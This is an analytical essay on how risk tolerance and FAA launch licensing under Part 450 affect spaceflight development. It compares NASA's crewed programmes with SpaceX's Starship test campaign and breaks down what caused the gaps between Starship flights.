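On 27 January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts inside Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal on the pad. NASA had not classed the test as hazardous because the rocket held no propellant. But the cabin was full of pure oxygen, and the crew could not open the inward-opening hatch in time. Afterwards NASA fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, removed much of the flammable material and stopped using pure oxygen on the pad. In response to the fire, Congress set up the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which compared Boeing with SpaceX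 half a century later.

After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA did not fly astronauts again for over 20 months. Yet it then sent a crew round the Moon on a type of rocket that had malfunctioned on its previous flight. Officials had become much stricter about fire and the spacecraft, but they still accepted other large risks to meet the deadline for a Moon landing.

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing seven people. Engineers at the company that made its boosters had advised against launching in the cold, and managers had overruled them. NASA grounded the Shuttle for 32 months, redesigned the boosters' joints and set up a separate safety office. The government also stopped using the Shuttle to launch commercial satellites, which uncrewed rockets could carry.

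After *Columbia* broke up in 2003, killing another seven, astronauts began to inspect the heat shield in orbit, and the government decided to retire the Shuttle. In a 2017 law that cited the *Columbia* investigation, Congress required NASA to treat minimising the chance of losing a crew as a critical priority of the commercial programme. Chaplain told the House committee that the programme's two capsules, Crew Dragon and Starliner, had to meet a much higher safety standard than the Shuttle's. But GAO found that NASA had no consistent way of calculating the chance of losing a crew, so the result could depend on who calculated it.

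Officials still accept that some missions will fail in programmes such as Commercial Lunar Payload Services, under which NASA pays companies less than $130 million on average to land instruments on the Moon. The Space Review counts one success, two partial failures, one complete failure and two cancellations. NASA caps its low-cost Discovery planetary missions at $500 million each, so it can buy almost four lunar landers for the price of one Discovery mission. If each lander had a 40 per cent chance of working, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one of four would work.

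NASA's handling of Starliner was closer to the old pattern. It eventually placed the 2024 crewed flight in its most serious class of mishap, although both astronauts came home safely. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* reported that managers would be replaced. NASA could bring the capsule back empty because it had another company's vehicle to carry the crew. Sanders told Congress in 2018 that NASA hired two companies partly so it would never have to accept a risk it disliked just to keep the station staffed.

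### Does good design make losses tolerable?

An engineer could object that this reverses cause and effect. On this view, SpaceX tolerates losing Starships because its designers made them out of cheap steel, planned to build them on a production line and flew them without crews. Tolerance comes from good design, and NASA would accept losses just as readily if it had a rocket like that.

The decision rule for when to test depends on both the probability of a failure and the loss it would cause, and designers can reduce either. They can reduce the loss even on crewed flights. Crew Dragon's escape engines can carry the capsule away from a failing rocket all the way to orbit, while the Shuttle had no comparable system. In October 2018 a Russian Soyuz rocket failed two minutes after launch, and its escape system saved both people aboard. The flight still counted as a failure, but Russia launched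 another crew less than two months later.

However, the people who set a programme's terms often determine its design too. Congress told NASA to build SLS from Shuttle hardware and existing contracts where practicable, so NASA's engineers were never free to propose a cheap steel rocket. Corona's rockets and cameras were expensive, but Eisenhower let the launches continue despite repeated failures. Ranger was uncrewed, but a manager still lost his job over its failures. Better design can make an organisation willing to accept a wider range of losses, but someone with money and authority still has to approve them.

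### The people on the ground

Hundreds of people work around a rocket even when it carries no crew. In 2003 a Brazilian rocket ignited by accident on its pad and killed 21 technicians. SpaceX warns investors in its prospectus that making and testing rockets could injure or kill people.

In 2023 Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported injuries at SpaceX since 2014, including crushed limbs, amputations and one death. In 2022 a part broke off a Raptor engine during a pressure test and fractured a technician's skull, leaving him in a coma. The injury rate at Starbase that year was 4.8 per 100 workers, against an average of 0.8 for the space industry. Starbase was also a construction site, and many of the injuries had nothing to do with flight testing, so these figures don't measure how much of the danger comes from build-and-test. But workers have more chances to get hurt when a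 team builds more vehicles, tests them more often and hurries to repair them.

Managers can also move risk from one group to another. For Shuttle launches, technicians strapped the astronauts in beside a fully fuelled rocket. SpaceX straps its crews in first, sends the technicians away and then loads the propellant. A Falcon 9 had exploded during propellant loading in 2016, and Chaplain told Congress that NASA still had concerns about the procedure. NASA eventually agreed to it. The astronauts are now aboard during fuelling, but they have an escape system, and the technicians, who have none, are miles away.

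## How launch licensing limits test flights

A launch licence mainly protects people who live or fly along a rocket's path. Most of them, unlike astronauts and technicians, have not chosen to work near rockets.

The FAA's launch licensing rules, known as Part 450 (eCFR, *Part 450—Launch and Reentry License Requirements*, 2020), took effect in March 2021. Five years later, the FAA (2026) announced that all licensing now runs under them. A licence lasts up to five years and can cover many launches of the same family of vehicles, so a company with a settled design does most of the licensing work once, while a company that keeps changing its rocket has to go back to the FAA much more often.

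### The steps

| Step | What happens | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and payload reviews | The FAA asks the Defense and State Departments, and sometimes NASA, whether the flight or its cargo raises problems | Consultation |
| Safety review | The company calculates the danger to the public, and the FAA checks the result | Technical analysis |
| Environmental review | The company or a consultant studies noise, water and wildlife; the FAA consults other agencies and often the public | Analysis, then consultation and waiting |
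| Insurance | The FAA estimates the largest damage claim that is reasonably likely, and the company buys cover | Analysis, then a purchase |
| Filings for each flight | The company sends its flight plan 60 days ahead and any updated safety analysis 30 days ahead | Analysis, with fixed notice periods |
| Licence change | The company applies again for whatever it wants to do differently | Any of the above |
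| Mishap investigation | The company looks for the cause and proposes repairs, and the FAA reviews them | Technical analysis, then review |

The FAA can agree to shorter notice periods. By law it must decide on an application within 180 days of accepting it as complete. Dave Cavossa, who heads an industry group, told Congress in September 2024 that companies could get "stuck in an endless back-and-forth process" before that acceptance, sometimes for years, according to The Space Review's *Pending regulatory approval*. More engineers could speed up the calculations but not shorten a public comment period.

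### How much danger the FAA allows

The main safety limit applies to *expected casualties*, the average number of outsiders that a flight would kill or seriously injure if the company could repeat it many times. Analysts list the ways the rocket could fail and add up

p₁ × c₁ + p₂ × c₂ + …

where each p is the chance of one kind of failure and each c is the average number of casualties if it happens. The total for a launch may not exceed 1 in 10,000.

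The FAA limits the expected casualties from a launch to 0.0001. If a prototype has a 50 per cent chance of breaking up, a breakup may cause no more than 0.0002 casualties on average, so the company has to fly it over almost empty sea. If the chance were 1 per cent, the average could be 0.01, which is 50 times as high, and the company could fly over more people. The FAA can therefore license a rocket that will probably explode, but the company has to estimate the reliability of a rocket that has hardly flown.

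No outsider may face more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty. A separate rule for people in aircraft requires the company to close enough airspace that the chance of dangerous debris hitting an aircraft is no more than one in a million.

Companies must also guard against rare accidents that would hurt many people at once, which an average can hide. Most use *flight abort*, a system that destroys a rocket or shuts down its engines if the rocket strays off course. They can instead show that no foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 casualties on average, or present a long record of reliable flights, which a new rocket does not have.

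Starship needed a waiver of the casualty limit because it was stopping just short of orbit. A vehicle that goes to orbit and comes back has a limit of 1 in 10,000 for the launch and another for the return, while a suborbital flight has a single limit for the whole trip. SpaceX asked for separate launch and return limits on 18 April 2024, and the FAA granted them on 31 July.

FAA's *Waiver of Launch Collective Risk Limit for a Near-Orbital Trajectory* (2024) calculates that if a Starship got stuck in orbit and came down at random, the risk to the public would be 40 to 50 times the limit, or roughly one casualty for every 200 to 250 such returns. Stopping short of orbit avoided that danger, so the waiver allowed SpaceX a higher calculated risk for a flight that was safer overall.

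### Insurance, changes and mishaps

The insurance covers harm to other people and their property, up to a legal maximum of $500 million for third-party claims, but not the loss of the rocket.

The rule that affects build-and-test most requires a company to apply for a licence change to alter the type of vehicle, the flight path, the landing site, the hazardous materials or anything critical to public safety. SpaceX can often swap a bracket or a heat-shield tile without a new approval, but it needs one to move a landing from the sea to the launch tower.

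The FAA also applies the rule to ground equipment. In September 2024 it proposed fining SpaceX more than $630,000 over two Falcon launches, partly because the company had used a new control room and a new fuel depot without approval. SpaceX replied that it had given enough notice of minor changes and that the FAA had failed to process them in time.

After a mishap, the company must notify the FAA within 24 hours, or immediately if someone has died or been seriously injured. It must send a preliminary report within five days. It must also find the root causes and take steps to prevent a repeat before the next flight, unless the FAA agrees otherwise.

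A company can avoid a long wait in two ways. The FAA can let it fly while the investigation is still open if the systems that protect the public worked properly, a practice that began during the first Trump administration. The company can also describe likely damage before the flight and ask the FAA not to treat it as a mishap. This exception suits prototypes, but it does not apply if anyone is seriously hurt, debris leaves the planned hazard area or outsiders' property is damaged.

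### Starship's first nine approvals

| Flight | Final approval | Launch | What the FAA had to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 April 2023 | 20 April 2023 | First licence |
| 2 | 15 November 2023 | 18 November 2023 | Repairs after Flight 1; new water system at the pad |
| 3 | 13 March 2024 | 14 March 2024 | Repairs after Flight 2; new path to the Indian Ocean |
| 4 | 4 June 2024 | 6 June 2024 | Which losses would count as mishaps |
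| 5 | 12 October 2024 | 13 October 2024 | First booster catch |
| 6 | 12 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 | Approved together with Flight 5 |
| 7 | 17 December 2024 | 16 January 2025 | New version of the ship |
| 8 | 26 February 2025 | 6 March 2025 | Whether to fly with the Flight 7 investigation open |
| 9 | 22 May 2025 | 27 May 2025 | Whether to fly with the Flight 8 investigation open |

SpaceX launched within eight days of approval on seven of these nine flights. The licence may have been the last obstacle each time, but the dates alone cannot show this, because FAA staff know the company's target dates and may plan their work around them.

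The environmental review for Flight 1 took the longest. The FAA published a draft on 17 September 2021, held two public hearings that October and extended the comment period. The final version came out on 13 June 2022, according to the FAA's *Archive of SpaceX Starship Super Heavy Project*, and found that the launches would not significantly harm the environment if SpaceX took certain precautions. SpaceX launched more than ten months later, so something other than this review held up the rocket for most of that time.

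The first launch then scattered concrete and started a fire. The damage included at least one nest of quail eggs and some blue land crabs, according to Houston Press. Environmental groups sued, arguing that the FAA should have prepared a full *environmental impact statement*, the most detailed kind of review. Judge Carl Nichols upheld the FAA's review, although he wrote that "parts of its analysis left something to be desired".

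On 8 September 2023, three days after Musk declared the next rocket ready, the FAA closed the Flight 1 mishap investigation with a list of 63 corrective actions. Before it could fly again, SpaceX had to complete the actions that affected public safety and get a licence change.

The FAA finished its safety review on 31 October, but the environmental work took two more weeks. SpaceX planned to spray large amounts of water at the pad and drop a new ring-shaped section, the interstage, into the sea. The FAA's *Written Re-evaluation of the 2022 Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment* examined whether the old review still covered these changes. The FAA also had to consult the US Fish and Wildlife Service again, and the new biological assessment ran to about 500 pages. On 15 November the FAA concluded that it did not need a new environmental assessment.

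For Flight 4, SpaceX described three ways it might lose the ship during re-entry or landing, and the FAA agreed beforehand that none would require an investigation. Pearlman (2024) posted the FAA's approval on 4 June, two days before launch.

### The Flight 5 dispute

SpaceX asked for another licence change so it could try to catch the booster at the launch tower (NASASpaceflight, 2024). The company said its vehicles had been ready since the first week of August 2024. It had expected a licence in mid-September, but the FAA then moved its estimate to late November.

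SpaceX published a long complaint on 10 September, during a House subcommittee hearing on launch licensing. The company blamed "superfluous environmental analysis" of the water system, the returning booster's sonic boom and the place where the interstage would fall. It argued that none of these affected safety. It said the Fish and Wildlife Service had already found the sonic booms harmless, and that a slightly larger affected area would not change that.

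FAA officials answered that SpaceX had changed the flight plan. Daleo reported in *SpaceX Takes Aim at FAA After Latest Starship Launch Delay* that the interstage would land somewhere new and that more people and animals would hear the sonic boom. The agency said it had received the details only in mid-August and then had to consult other agencies. Kelvin Coleman, who ran its commercial space office, told the subcommittee that SpaceX had chosen to seek approval one mission at a time. His colleague Dan Murray said the next day that the environmental review was determining the schedule, but the safety review was also unfinished.

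The argument got worse two weeks later, when FAA administrator Mike Whitaker told Congress that the delay was necessary and that SpaceX had failed to provide a sonic boom analysis, according to FLYING's *SpaceX Starship Launch Delay ‘Necessary,’ FAA Administrator Tells Congress*. He also blamed SpaceX for applying without disclosing that it was violating Texas law. SpaceX wrote that every statement he had made was incorrect. At least one was incorrect, because Whitaker said that the company had "launched without a permit", while the FAA's own case was that SpaceX had broken the terms of licences it held.

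The FAA approved the flight on 12 October, more than six weeks before its latest estimate. It again found that the 2022 environmental review was still valid. That supports SpaceX's view that the changes were harmless, but the FAA had to consult the other agencies before it could properly reach that finding. SpaceX also supplied the new details after the date it says the rocket was ready. If it had sent them in June, the FAA might have finished in August. The FAA's estimate was also poor, and it is hard to tell whether its staff had been too cautious or pressure from Congress made them work faster.

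The new licence covered several missions on the same flight profile, and the FAA approved the plan for Flight 6 at the same time, according to West Hawaii Today's *FAA approves SpaceX Starship 5 flight set for Sunday*. SpaceX launched Flight 6 37 days after Flight 5, the shortest gap between consecutive flights among the first 15 Starship flights. Approving a range of flights in advance seems to suit build-and-test much better than requiring a new application for each flight, provided the company can describe the range before it knows what will break.

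The work was slow partly because of a staff shortage. Murray said his office recorded hundreds of hours of overtime each month, about 80 per cent of it on SpaceX work. The same staff were moving older licences to Part 450, and by September 2024 they had moved only six of about 30. Murray conceded that the rule was imperfect but said "it's not broken".

### Debris over the Caribbean

In its 2022 review, the FAA predicted that Starship would have only "minor or minimal" effects on air traffic. In early 2025, two Starships broke up over busy airways, according to a ProPublica investigation.

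Flight 7 exploded on 16 January with at least 11 aircraft in the area that the FAA then closed. They got out within 15 minutes, but the FAA kept the area closed for another 71 minutes, and other flights had to circle. An Iberia airliner from Madrid, with 283 people on board, ran low on fuel. A controller warned the crew that they would cross the debris zone at their own risk. They crossed it and landed safely in Puerto Rico. Pieces of the ship fell across an area almost the size of New Jersey. Some landed on beaches and roads in the Turks and Caicos Islands, where one damaged a car, but nobody was hurt.

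The Air Line Pilots Association, which represents more than 80,000 pilots, asked the FAA to suspend Starship tests until SpaceX had found and corrected the cause of Flight 7's failure. The FAA cleared Flight 8 while the investigation was open, after confirming that safety systems such as self-destruction had worked on Flight 7. This time it warned pilots of possible debris zones before launch. Flight 8 broke up on 6 March while at least five aircraft were in those zones. A Frontier Airlines pilot told passengers that they had to turn back because they were "too close to the debris".

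Coleman told ProPublica that the risk from these mishaps "was within the acceptable limits of our regulations". That can be true even though pilots had to flee, because the limit applies to the chance of a collision, not to disruption. The FAA also said a catastrophe was extremely improbable.

The US Space Force told the FAA that all the debris from Flight 8 had come down after about 30 minutes, but it had relied on computer models rather than tracking the pieces. SpaceX's Shana Diez told a conference that the debris from Flight 7 had taken "hours" to come down, although the FAA had reopened the airspace after 86 minutes. SpaceX told the government where it thought the pieces fell, but nobody has published the data, so outsiders cannot check either statement.

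Two breakups without an aircraft being hit prove very little about the risk, because the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of a hit per breakup is still 78 per cent. The true chance is surely far lower, but that judgement has to rest on models. Aaron Boley, a professor who studies the danger, said that 300 grams of debris could destroy an airliner, and much larger pieces of Starship, including intact tanks, have washed up on beaches.

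British officials asked the United States to change Flight 9's path or take other precautions, because they feared for the UK's Caribbean territories. The FAA kept the path, but before the launch it closed a 1,600-nautical-mile strip of airspace and required SpaceX to fly outside peak hours. It expected the launch to affect at least 175 airline flights. The booster exploded over the Gulf and the ship over the Indian Ocean, and according to the FAA no debris fell outside the closed area.

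Closing more airspace in advance makes a failure less dangerous, but it disrupts airlines even when the launch succeeds. If each launch affects 175 flights, 25 Starship launches a year would affect about 4,400. SpaceX may need smaller closures as Starship becomes more reliable.

### From five launches a year to 25

SpaceX was originally allowed up to five Starship launches a year from Texas. The FAA's comment period on raising the limit to 25 closed on 17 January 2025, the day after Flight 7 exploded. One airline captain submitted a comment opposing any increase until the FAA had reviewed the accident. The agency finished reviewing the proposed increase on 24 April and approved it in May, while the Flight 8 investigation was still open.

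The higher limit has not mattered yet, because SpaceX flew five times in 2025, which the old limit would also have allowed. But SpaceX wants to launch far more often, and in October 2026 the FAA began reviewing up to 100 Texas launches a year in a first phase and up to 456 a year in a second, according to the FAA's *SpaceX Starship Super Heavy Project at the Boca Chica Launch Site*. SpaceX would launch only from Monday to Friday in the second phase, so 456 launches a year would average almost two each working day. Comments on what the review should cover close on 7 December 2026.

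The FAA has become faster at completing its environmental assessments for Starship in Texas:

| Subject | Draft | Final | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original launch programme | 17 September 2021 | 13 June 2022 | 269 |
| Increase to 25 launches a year | 29 July 2024 | 24 April 2025 | 269 |
| New launch paths and ship landings in Texas | 19 September 2025 | 12 February 2026 | 146 |
| Emergency landing areas in the Pacific and another return path | 13 July 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 49 |

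The later reviews covered less ground and could build on the earlier ones, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement. The figures also leave out the work done before each draft. SpaceX will also have a second site in Florida, where the FAA approved Starship launches in February 2026 despite significant environmental concerns (Williams, 2026, *Feds issue environmental approval for SpaceX rocket launches in Florida*).

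### Rules in force and rules proposed

The government is now rewriting much of this process, but very little of the new text had taken effect by early December 2026.

| Date | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August 2025 | Executive Order 14335, telling agencies to speed up commercial space approvals | In force, but does not itself change Part 450 |
| 30 July 2026 | Power to waive requirements under 13 laws, mostly environmental | Proposed |
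| 6 October 2026 | Five rules to simplify applications | Proposed |
| 9 November 2026 | Three changes to safety analysis | Proposed; comments close on 9 December |
| 9 November 2026 | Corrections of six errors and inconsistencies | In force, with no change to companies' duties |
| 2027 | Broader overhaul of licensing | Planned |

In November 2024, under President Biden, the FAA (2024) set up a committee to help it revise Part 450. President Trump's later executive order went further and told the transportation secretary to "reevaluate, amend, or rescind" the rules as appropriate, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026).

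The October proposals mostly concern paperwork. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions*, companies could apply electronically, combine three safety analyses in one submission and skip an analysis if they had already met the requirement another way. They would also have more freedom to show that a different method is equally safe.

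One of the November proposals would let a company switch flight abort off for one phase of a flight and back on later. Another would clarify a casualty calculation that some applicants had misread. Under the third, which covers vehicles that fall from orbit out of control, a company could show that its vehicle would break into pieces unlikely to hurt several people at once, instead of calculating the casualties from each foreseeable failure. The FAA estimates that this would save an applicant about 60 hours of engineering work, worth $5,777, which is too little to noticeably change how often anyone flies.

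The July proposal could matter much more, because environmental consultation was the last part of the review to finish before Flight 2 and, by the FAA's account, set the schedule for Flight 5. The proposal would let the FAA waive all or part of laws such as the National Environmental Policy Act and the Endangered Species Act (Pawlyk, 2026, *FAA seeks to ease environmental reviews for commercial space launches*). The FAA would first have to consult the responsible agency and decide that the requirement was not needed to protect public health and safety, property, national security or foreign policy (Jones, 2026, *FAA Environmental Waivers Raise Community Concerns*). A requirement that protects only wildlife would seem to qualify for a waiver.

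Supporters argue that these reviews cause needless delay, and the FAA did find in both Starship re-evaluations that it needed no new assessment. Opponents can reply that agencies find harmful plans, and get companies to change them, only when someone requires a review. PEER's *Groups Demand FAA Reject Rule Waiving Environmental Requirements for Commercial Rocket Launches* (2026) argues that the change would undermine protection of wildlife, water and public health. FLYING reports that aviation safety advocates also object because more launches would mean more debris and disruption. The casualty limits, airspace closures and mishap investigations would still apply under the waivers, and lawsuits could delay the waivers' use.

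The FAA's future licensing workload is very uncertain. The agency authorised 204 launches, re-entries and other commercial space operations in the 2025 fiscal year and forecast 507 for 2036 (Walsh, *FAA Proposes Streamlining Commercial Space Licensing*). By November 2026 it expected 10,000 a year by 2035 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*). The higher forecast matches a new national policy on space transportation (Inman, Baumgaertner et al., 2026, *U.S. Space Dominance*), so it may reflect the government's hopes more than what companies are likely to fly. The FAA is hiring more licensing staff and has asked for ideas on new spaceports and launch routes, but it has not yet settled how that many rockets would share the sky with airliners.

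## What determines the time between flights

Starship's first 15 flights spanned 1,303 days, from April 2023 to November 2026, with 14 intervals averaging 93 days. Development time after the first flight depends on both the number of intervals and their average length. The number depends mostly on how many faults the team has to find by flying. The length is harder to explain, because engineers, factory workers, pad crews and regulators work at the same time, and a delay in one job may not delay the launch.

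SpaceX needs a vehicle, a pad and a licence for each flight. If V, P and L are the days on which each becomes ready, counted from the previous launch, then

interval = the largest of V, P and L, plus C

where C covers final preparations, bad weather and late repairs. Before Flight 2, Musk declared the rocket ready on day 138, the licence came on day 209 and the launch followed on day 212. A faster licence could have saved at most 71 days, because after that SpaceX would have been waiting for the rocket. A faster factory would have saved nothing.

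The three dates also affect one another. After a failure, SpaceX has to find the cause before it can finish repairing the next vehicle, and the FAA often wants to know the cause before it changes the licence. A slow diagnosis can therefore delay both the repairs and the licence change.

### The 14 intervals

| Before flight | Days | Main cause | Dated evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
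| 2 | 212 | Repairs to the rocket and pad, then the licence | Rocket declared ready on day 138; licence on day 209 | Fairly high |
| 3 | 117 | Finding and fixing faults | Last failure report finished on day 90; licence on day 116 | Medium |
| 4 | 84 | Work on the pad and vehicle | Full fuelling rehearsal on day 75; licence on day 82 | Fairly high |
| 5 | 129 | Licence | Rocket declared ready on day 63; licence on day 128 | Medium |
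| 6 | 37 | Ordinary preparation | FAA had approved it along with Flight 5 | High |
| 7 | 58 | First V2 ship | Licence on day 28, with the ship still in preparation | High |
| 8 | 49 | Repairs after a lost ship | FAA approval on day 41 | Medium |
| 9 | 82 | Repairs after a lost ship | FAA approval on day 77 | Medium |
| 10 | 91 | Ship destroyed on its test stand | Explosion on day 22 | High |
| 11 | 48 | Ordinary preparation | Same version; no ship lost on the previous flight | Medium |
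| 12 | 221 | New version, new pad and a wrecked booster | Booster wrecked on day 39 | High overall; low on which came last |
| 13 | 63 | Investigation and repairs, then an engine problem | Engines shut down on the pad on day 55 | Medium |
| 14 | 66 | Ordinary preparation | Booster rolled out to the pad on day 58 | Low |
| 15 | 46 | Ordinary preparation | Both stages had fired their engines by day 29 | Low |

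The median is 74 days, well below the mean, because two intervals lasted more than 200 days. Adding up the days by main cause gives a rough picture of what SpaceX was waiting for:

| Cause | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and repair after a loss in flight | 452 | 35% |
| Ordinary preparation of the vehicle and pad | 345 | 26% |
| New versions and a new pad | 279 | 21% |
| Waiting for a licence with the rocket declared ready | 136 | 10% |
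| Ship lost in a ground test | 91 | 7% |

This crude breakdown splits the intervals before Flights 2 and 5 between the licence and other work, and assigns each of the others to a single cause. For example, SpaceX also repaired faults before Flight 4, and counting those 84 days as repairs would raise the first share to 41 per cent.

### Waiting for the FAA

The longest licence wait came before Flight 2. In the first 138 days after Flight 1, SpaceX rebuilt the pad and made "well over a thousand" changes to the rocket, Musk said, according to SpaceNews. The last review to finish, on wildlife, formally began on 19 October 2023, 44 days after Musk declared the rocket ready. The Fish and Wildlife Service had up to 135 days for it and took 27. More than half of the licence wait had therefore passed before the review began, which suggests that preparing the paperwork took longer than reviewing it.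 After receiving the licence, SpaceX delayed the launch by a day to repair the mechanism that moves a steering fin.

Companies can be too quick to blame the licence for a delay. SpaceX's wait for its Flight 3 licence was partly a wait for work by its own engineers. On 9 January 2024, SpaceX's Jessica Jensen told reporters that the licence was the main factor setting the flight's date, and that SpaceX aimed to have the hardware ready that month (SpaceNews). By late February the company had aborted two fuelling rehearsals and was preparing for another. The report on the lost booster was finished on 5 February and the one on the ship on 16 February (NASASpaceflight, 2024). The FAA closed the case on 26 February but was still expecting more information from SpaceX for the licence, SpaceNews reported.

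On 28 May 2024, the FAA decided that the losses on Flight 3 had not endangered the public, and it let SpaceX proceed to Flight 4 while the investigation continued. NASASpaceflight (2024) reports that this was the first time a Starship had returned to flight that way. SpaceX completed a full fuelling rehearsal the same day. An attempt eight days earlier had fallen short, at a pad where the company had just replaced much of the propellant storage. The licence came a week after the successful rehearsal, so waiting for it can't have added much to the time between flights.

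Flight 5 is the strongest evidence that the FAA lengthens the time between flights. SpaceX announced on 8 August 2024 that the rocket was ready, and the FAA issued the licence 65 days later. By the company's account, it therefore spent about half of the 129 days between Flights 4 and 5 waiting. There are three reasons to be careful with that figure.

SpaceX still had useful work to do while it waited. Its announcement, quoted in Digital Trends (2024), also said that it would run more tests for catching the booster. The Space Review reports that SpaceX stacked the rocket in late September and again called it ready. The wait was probably closer to 65 days than to the roughly 21 days counted from the stacking, because SpaceX had little reason to stack the rocket sooner without a licence.

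SpaceX could also have flown in August by repeating Flight 4. The FAA told Daleo that the existing licence covered more flights of the same vehicle on the same path, and that SpaceX had chosen to change both. SpaceX in effect accepted a longer interval in exchange for the first booster catch, which taught its engineers much more than a repeat would have.

SpaceX then recovered some of the lost time by launching Flight 6 37 days after Flight 5. It had tested the Flight 6 vehicles while waiting to launch Flight 5, and it already had approval for both flights. According to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX targets Starship Flight 6 launch on November 18* (2024), this was the first time SpaceX could announce a launch date that didn't depend on the FAA. The intervals before Flights 5 and 6 average 83 days, which is ordinary for Starship.

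If SpaceX had received both late licences on the day it declared the rockets ready, and nothing else had changed, the average interval would have been 83 days instead of 93. If licensing also added two weeks before each of Flights 3, 4, 8 and 9, which is a high estimate at least for Flight 4, the total licensing delay would rise to 192 days, or 15 per cent of the 1,303 days.

Licensing could still have caused some delay on later flights. SpaceX needed a waiver before a ship could return to Texas, according to the *S-1/A*, its amended share prospectus. But the known dates mostly point to hardware as the cause of delays. Aviation Week reported that closing the Flight 12 investigation had cleared SpaceX to launch from 16 July 2026. The engines shut down on the pad that day, which delayed the launch by another eight days. SpaceX then moved Flight 14 from 22 to 28 September without giving a reason,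 according to Wall (2026), in *SpaceX pushes next Starship launch back to Sept. 28*. Its booster did not leave for the pad until late on 20 September, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX’s Super Heavy booster arrives at pad* (2026), which would have left very little time to prepare for the original date anyway.

### Vehicles and pads

Three of the shortest intervals, before Flights 6, 11 and 15, lasted 37, 48 and 46 days. During them, SpaceX was not changing to a new version or recovering from a lost ship, and it had no known licence delay. It therefore seems to need about six weeks to finish, test and stack the next vehicle and prepare the pad. At the average length of these three, all 14 intervals would have taken about 610 days, less than half the actual total.

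Even that pace would give about eight flights a year, far fewer than the 25 that the FAA has allowed in Texas since May 2025. Sacra's *FAA Authorizes 25 Starship Launches* argues that the higher limit let SpaceX start operating Starship more like a factory product. SpaceX still flew only five times in 2025, three of them after the change, though the FAA's limit would no longer have prevented a sixth flight.

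A shortage of vehicles does not fully explain the low rate either. According to SpaceNews, SpaceX official Nick Cummings said in February 2024 that four sets of ships and boosters were "basically already built", and the FAA's Kelvin Coleman said that the company had proposed at least nine launches for the year. It launched four. SpaceX kept modifying the vehicles it had built, as when it replaced the Flight 5 ship's heat shield, and a stock of finished rockets is less useful when each flight changes the design of the next rocket.

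Pads may be the tighter limit. The first 11 flights all used one pad, which SpaceX then closed for rebuilding, and the next four used a second. SpaceX has therefore never had two working Starship pads in Texas at once. If a pad needs a month of repairs and preparation after every launch, it allows at most 12 launches a year, however many rockets are waiting. SpaceX says in its prospectus that Starship could miss its goals if the company lacks enough working pads or propellant plants.

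The 221 days before Flight 12 were the longest interval and the hardest to break down by cause. SpaceX was introducing a new ship, booster and engine, moving to the new pad, and replacing a booster that a pressure test had wrecked in November 2025. Flight 12 launched 182 days after that accident. The accident may have delayed the flight by months if the replacement booster was the last thing ready, or not at all if the pad was. The FAA finished its environmental review of new launch paths in February 2026, more than three months before the launch, so the review probably didn't delay it.

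SpaceX's prospectus attributes past and possible future Starship delays to technical problems, manufacturing, suppliers, launch pads, lost vehicles, regulation and redesign, but SpaceX does not rank these causes. Companies write such lists to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the list includes almost every possible cause and gives little indication of which mattered most.

### The three-year gap between SLS flights

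NASA took 1,232 days to get from Artemis I to Artemis II, almost as long as the 14 intervals between Starship flights combined. The commercial licensing process that SpaceX complains about can't explain that gap. US commercial launch law exempts launches that the government carries out for itself, so NASA needs no FAA licence to fly SLS, though it still has to satisfy its own safety reviewers, the launch range and environmental law.

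NASA spent about two of those years investigating Orion's heat shield. In January 2024 it also postponed the mission over faults in the capsule's life-support electronics. It began stacking the rocket in November 2024 and launched about 16 months later, after the hydrogen leaks and the helium fault. NASA therefore spent much of the gap on engineering work to understand and correct faults, and much of the rest on slow work on the ground.

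Low risk tolerance made both parts longer. NASA eventually flew the crew with the same heat-shield design on a gentler re-entry path, so in principle it could have tested that path much earlier with another uncrewed capsule. But it had no spare rocket, because it had never planned to use SLS for such a test. An organisation that does not intend to lose vehicles has little reason to build extra ones, so it can't fly quickly even when a flight would be worth the risk.

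### Do tolerance and licensing matter more than design?

Licensing accounts for roughly a tenth of the time between Starship flights and none of the gap between SLS flights. People often blame slow hardware development on regulators and fear of failure, and say that cleverer engineers would make little difference. Licensing is a weaker explanation than fear of failure. It may be a bigger obstacle for a small company with fewer staff to deal with the FAA, or for SpaceX if it ever approaches 25 launches a year.

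Risk tolerance also affects the time between flights, but the table of causes omits it because it was much the same throughout the Starship programme. Its effect shows when two programmes are compared. After a Crew Dragon exploded on a test stand in April 2019, the next Crew Dragon flight, an uncrewed test of the escape system, came 274 days later. After a Starship exploded on its stand in June 2025, SpaceX launched another 69 days later. SpaceX built both vehicles, and nobody was aboard either of those next flights. Some of the difference came from the faults themselves, since the Crew Dragon explosion involved the escape system that the next flight was meant to test. But SpaceX also had to convince NASA that the capsule would be safe for astronauts, while no customer was planning to board the next Starship.

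The Corona spy satellites are further evidence that tolerance for failure shortens the time between flights. Their engineers had very little computing power by modern standards, yet the Air Force launched one about every 44 days, more often than SpaceX has launched Starship. However, Corona's rockets were much smaller than Starship, and success still came slowly because the programme needed so many flights.

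Tolerance can also shorten an interval without saving time overall. SpaceX flew again 49 days after losing the first V2 ship. Reuters' *US FAA closes one of two SpaceX Starship probes* reports that the FAA allowed this while its review was still open, after SpaceX said it had taken 11 corrective actions. The ship on Flight 8 failed at a similar point in its climb, and Flight 9 came 82 days later. SpaceX says the two ships failed for different reasons, so a longer pause before Flight 8 might have saved a flight, but only if the engineers had used it to find the fault that caused the second failure.

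Design work could account for much more of the delay between flights than it appears to, because a lot of it is counted under other names. "Investigation" includes diagnosis, "repair" includes choosing and checking a new design, and a new version begins as thousands of drawings. In the Starship record, repairs after losses in flight and changes of version together cover 731 days, or 56 per cent of the total. Workers spent much of that time welding, rebuilding the pads and testing engines, and nobody outside SpaceX knows how often they were waiting for a design. But if design work held up the launch on only 19 per cent of those days, about 136, it caused as much delay as the two long licence waits.

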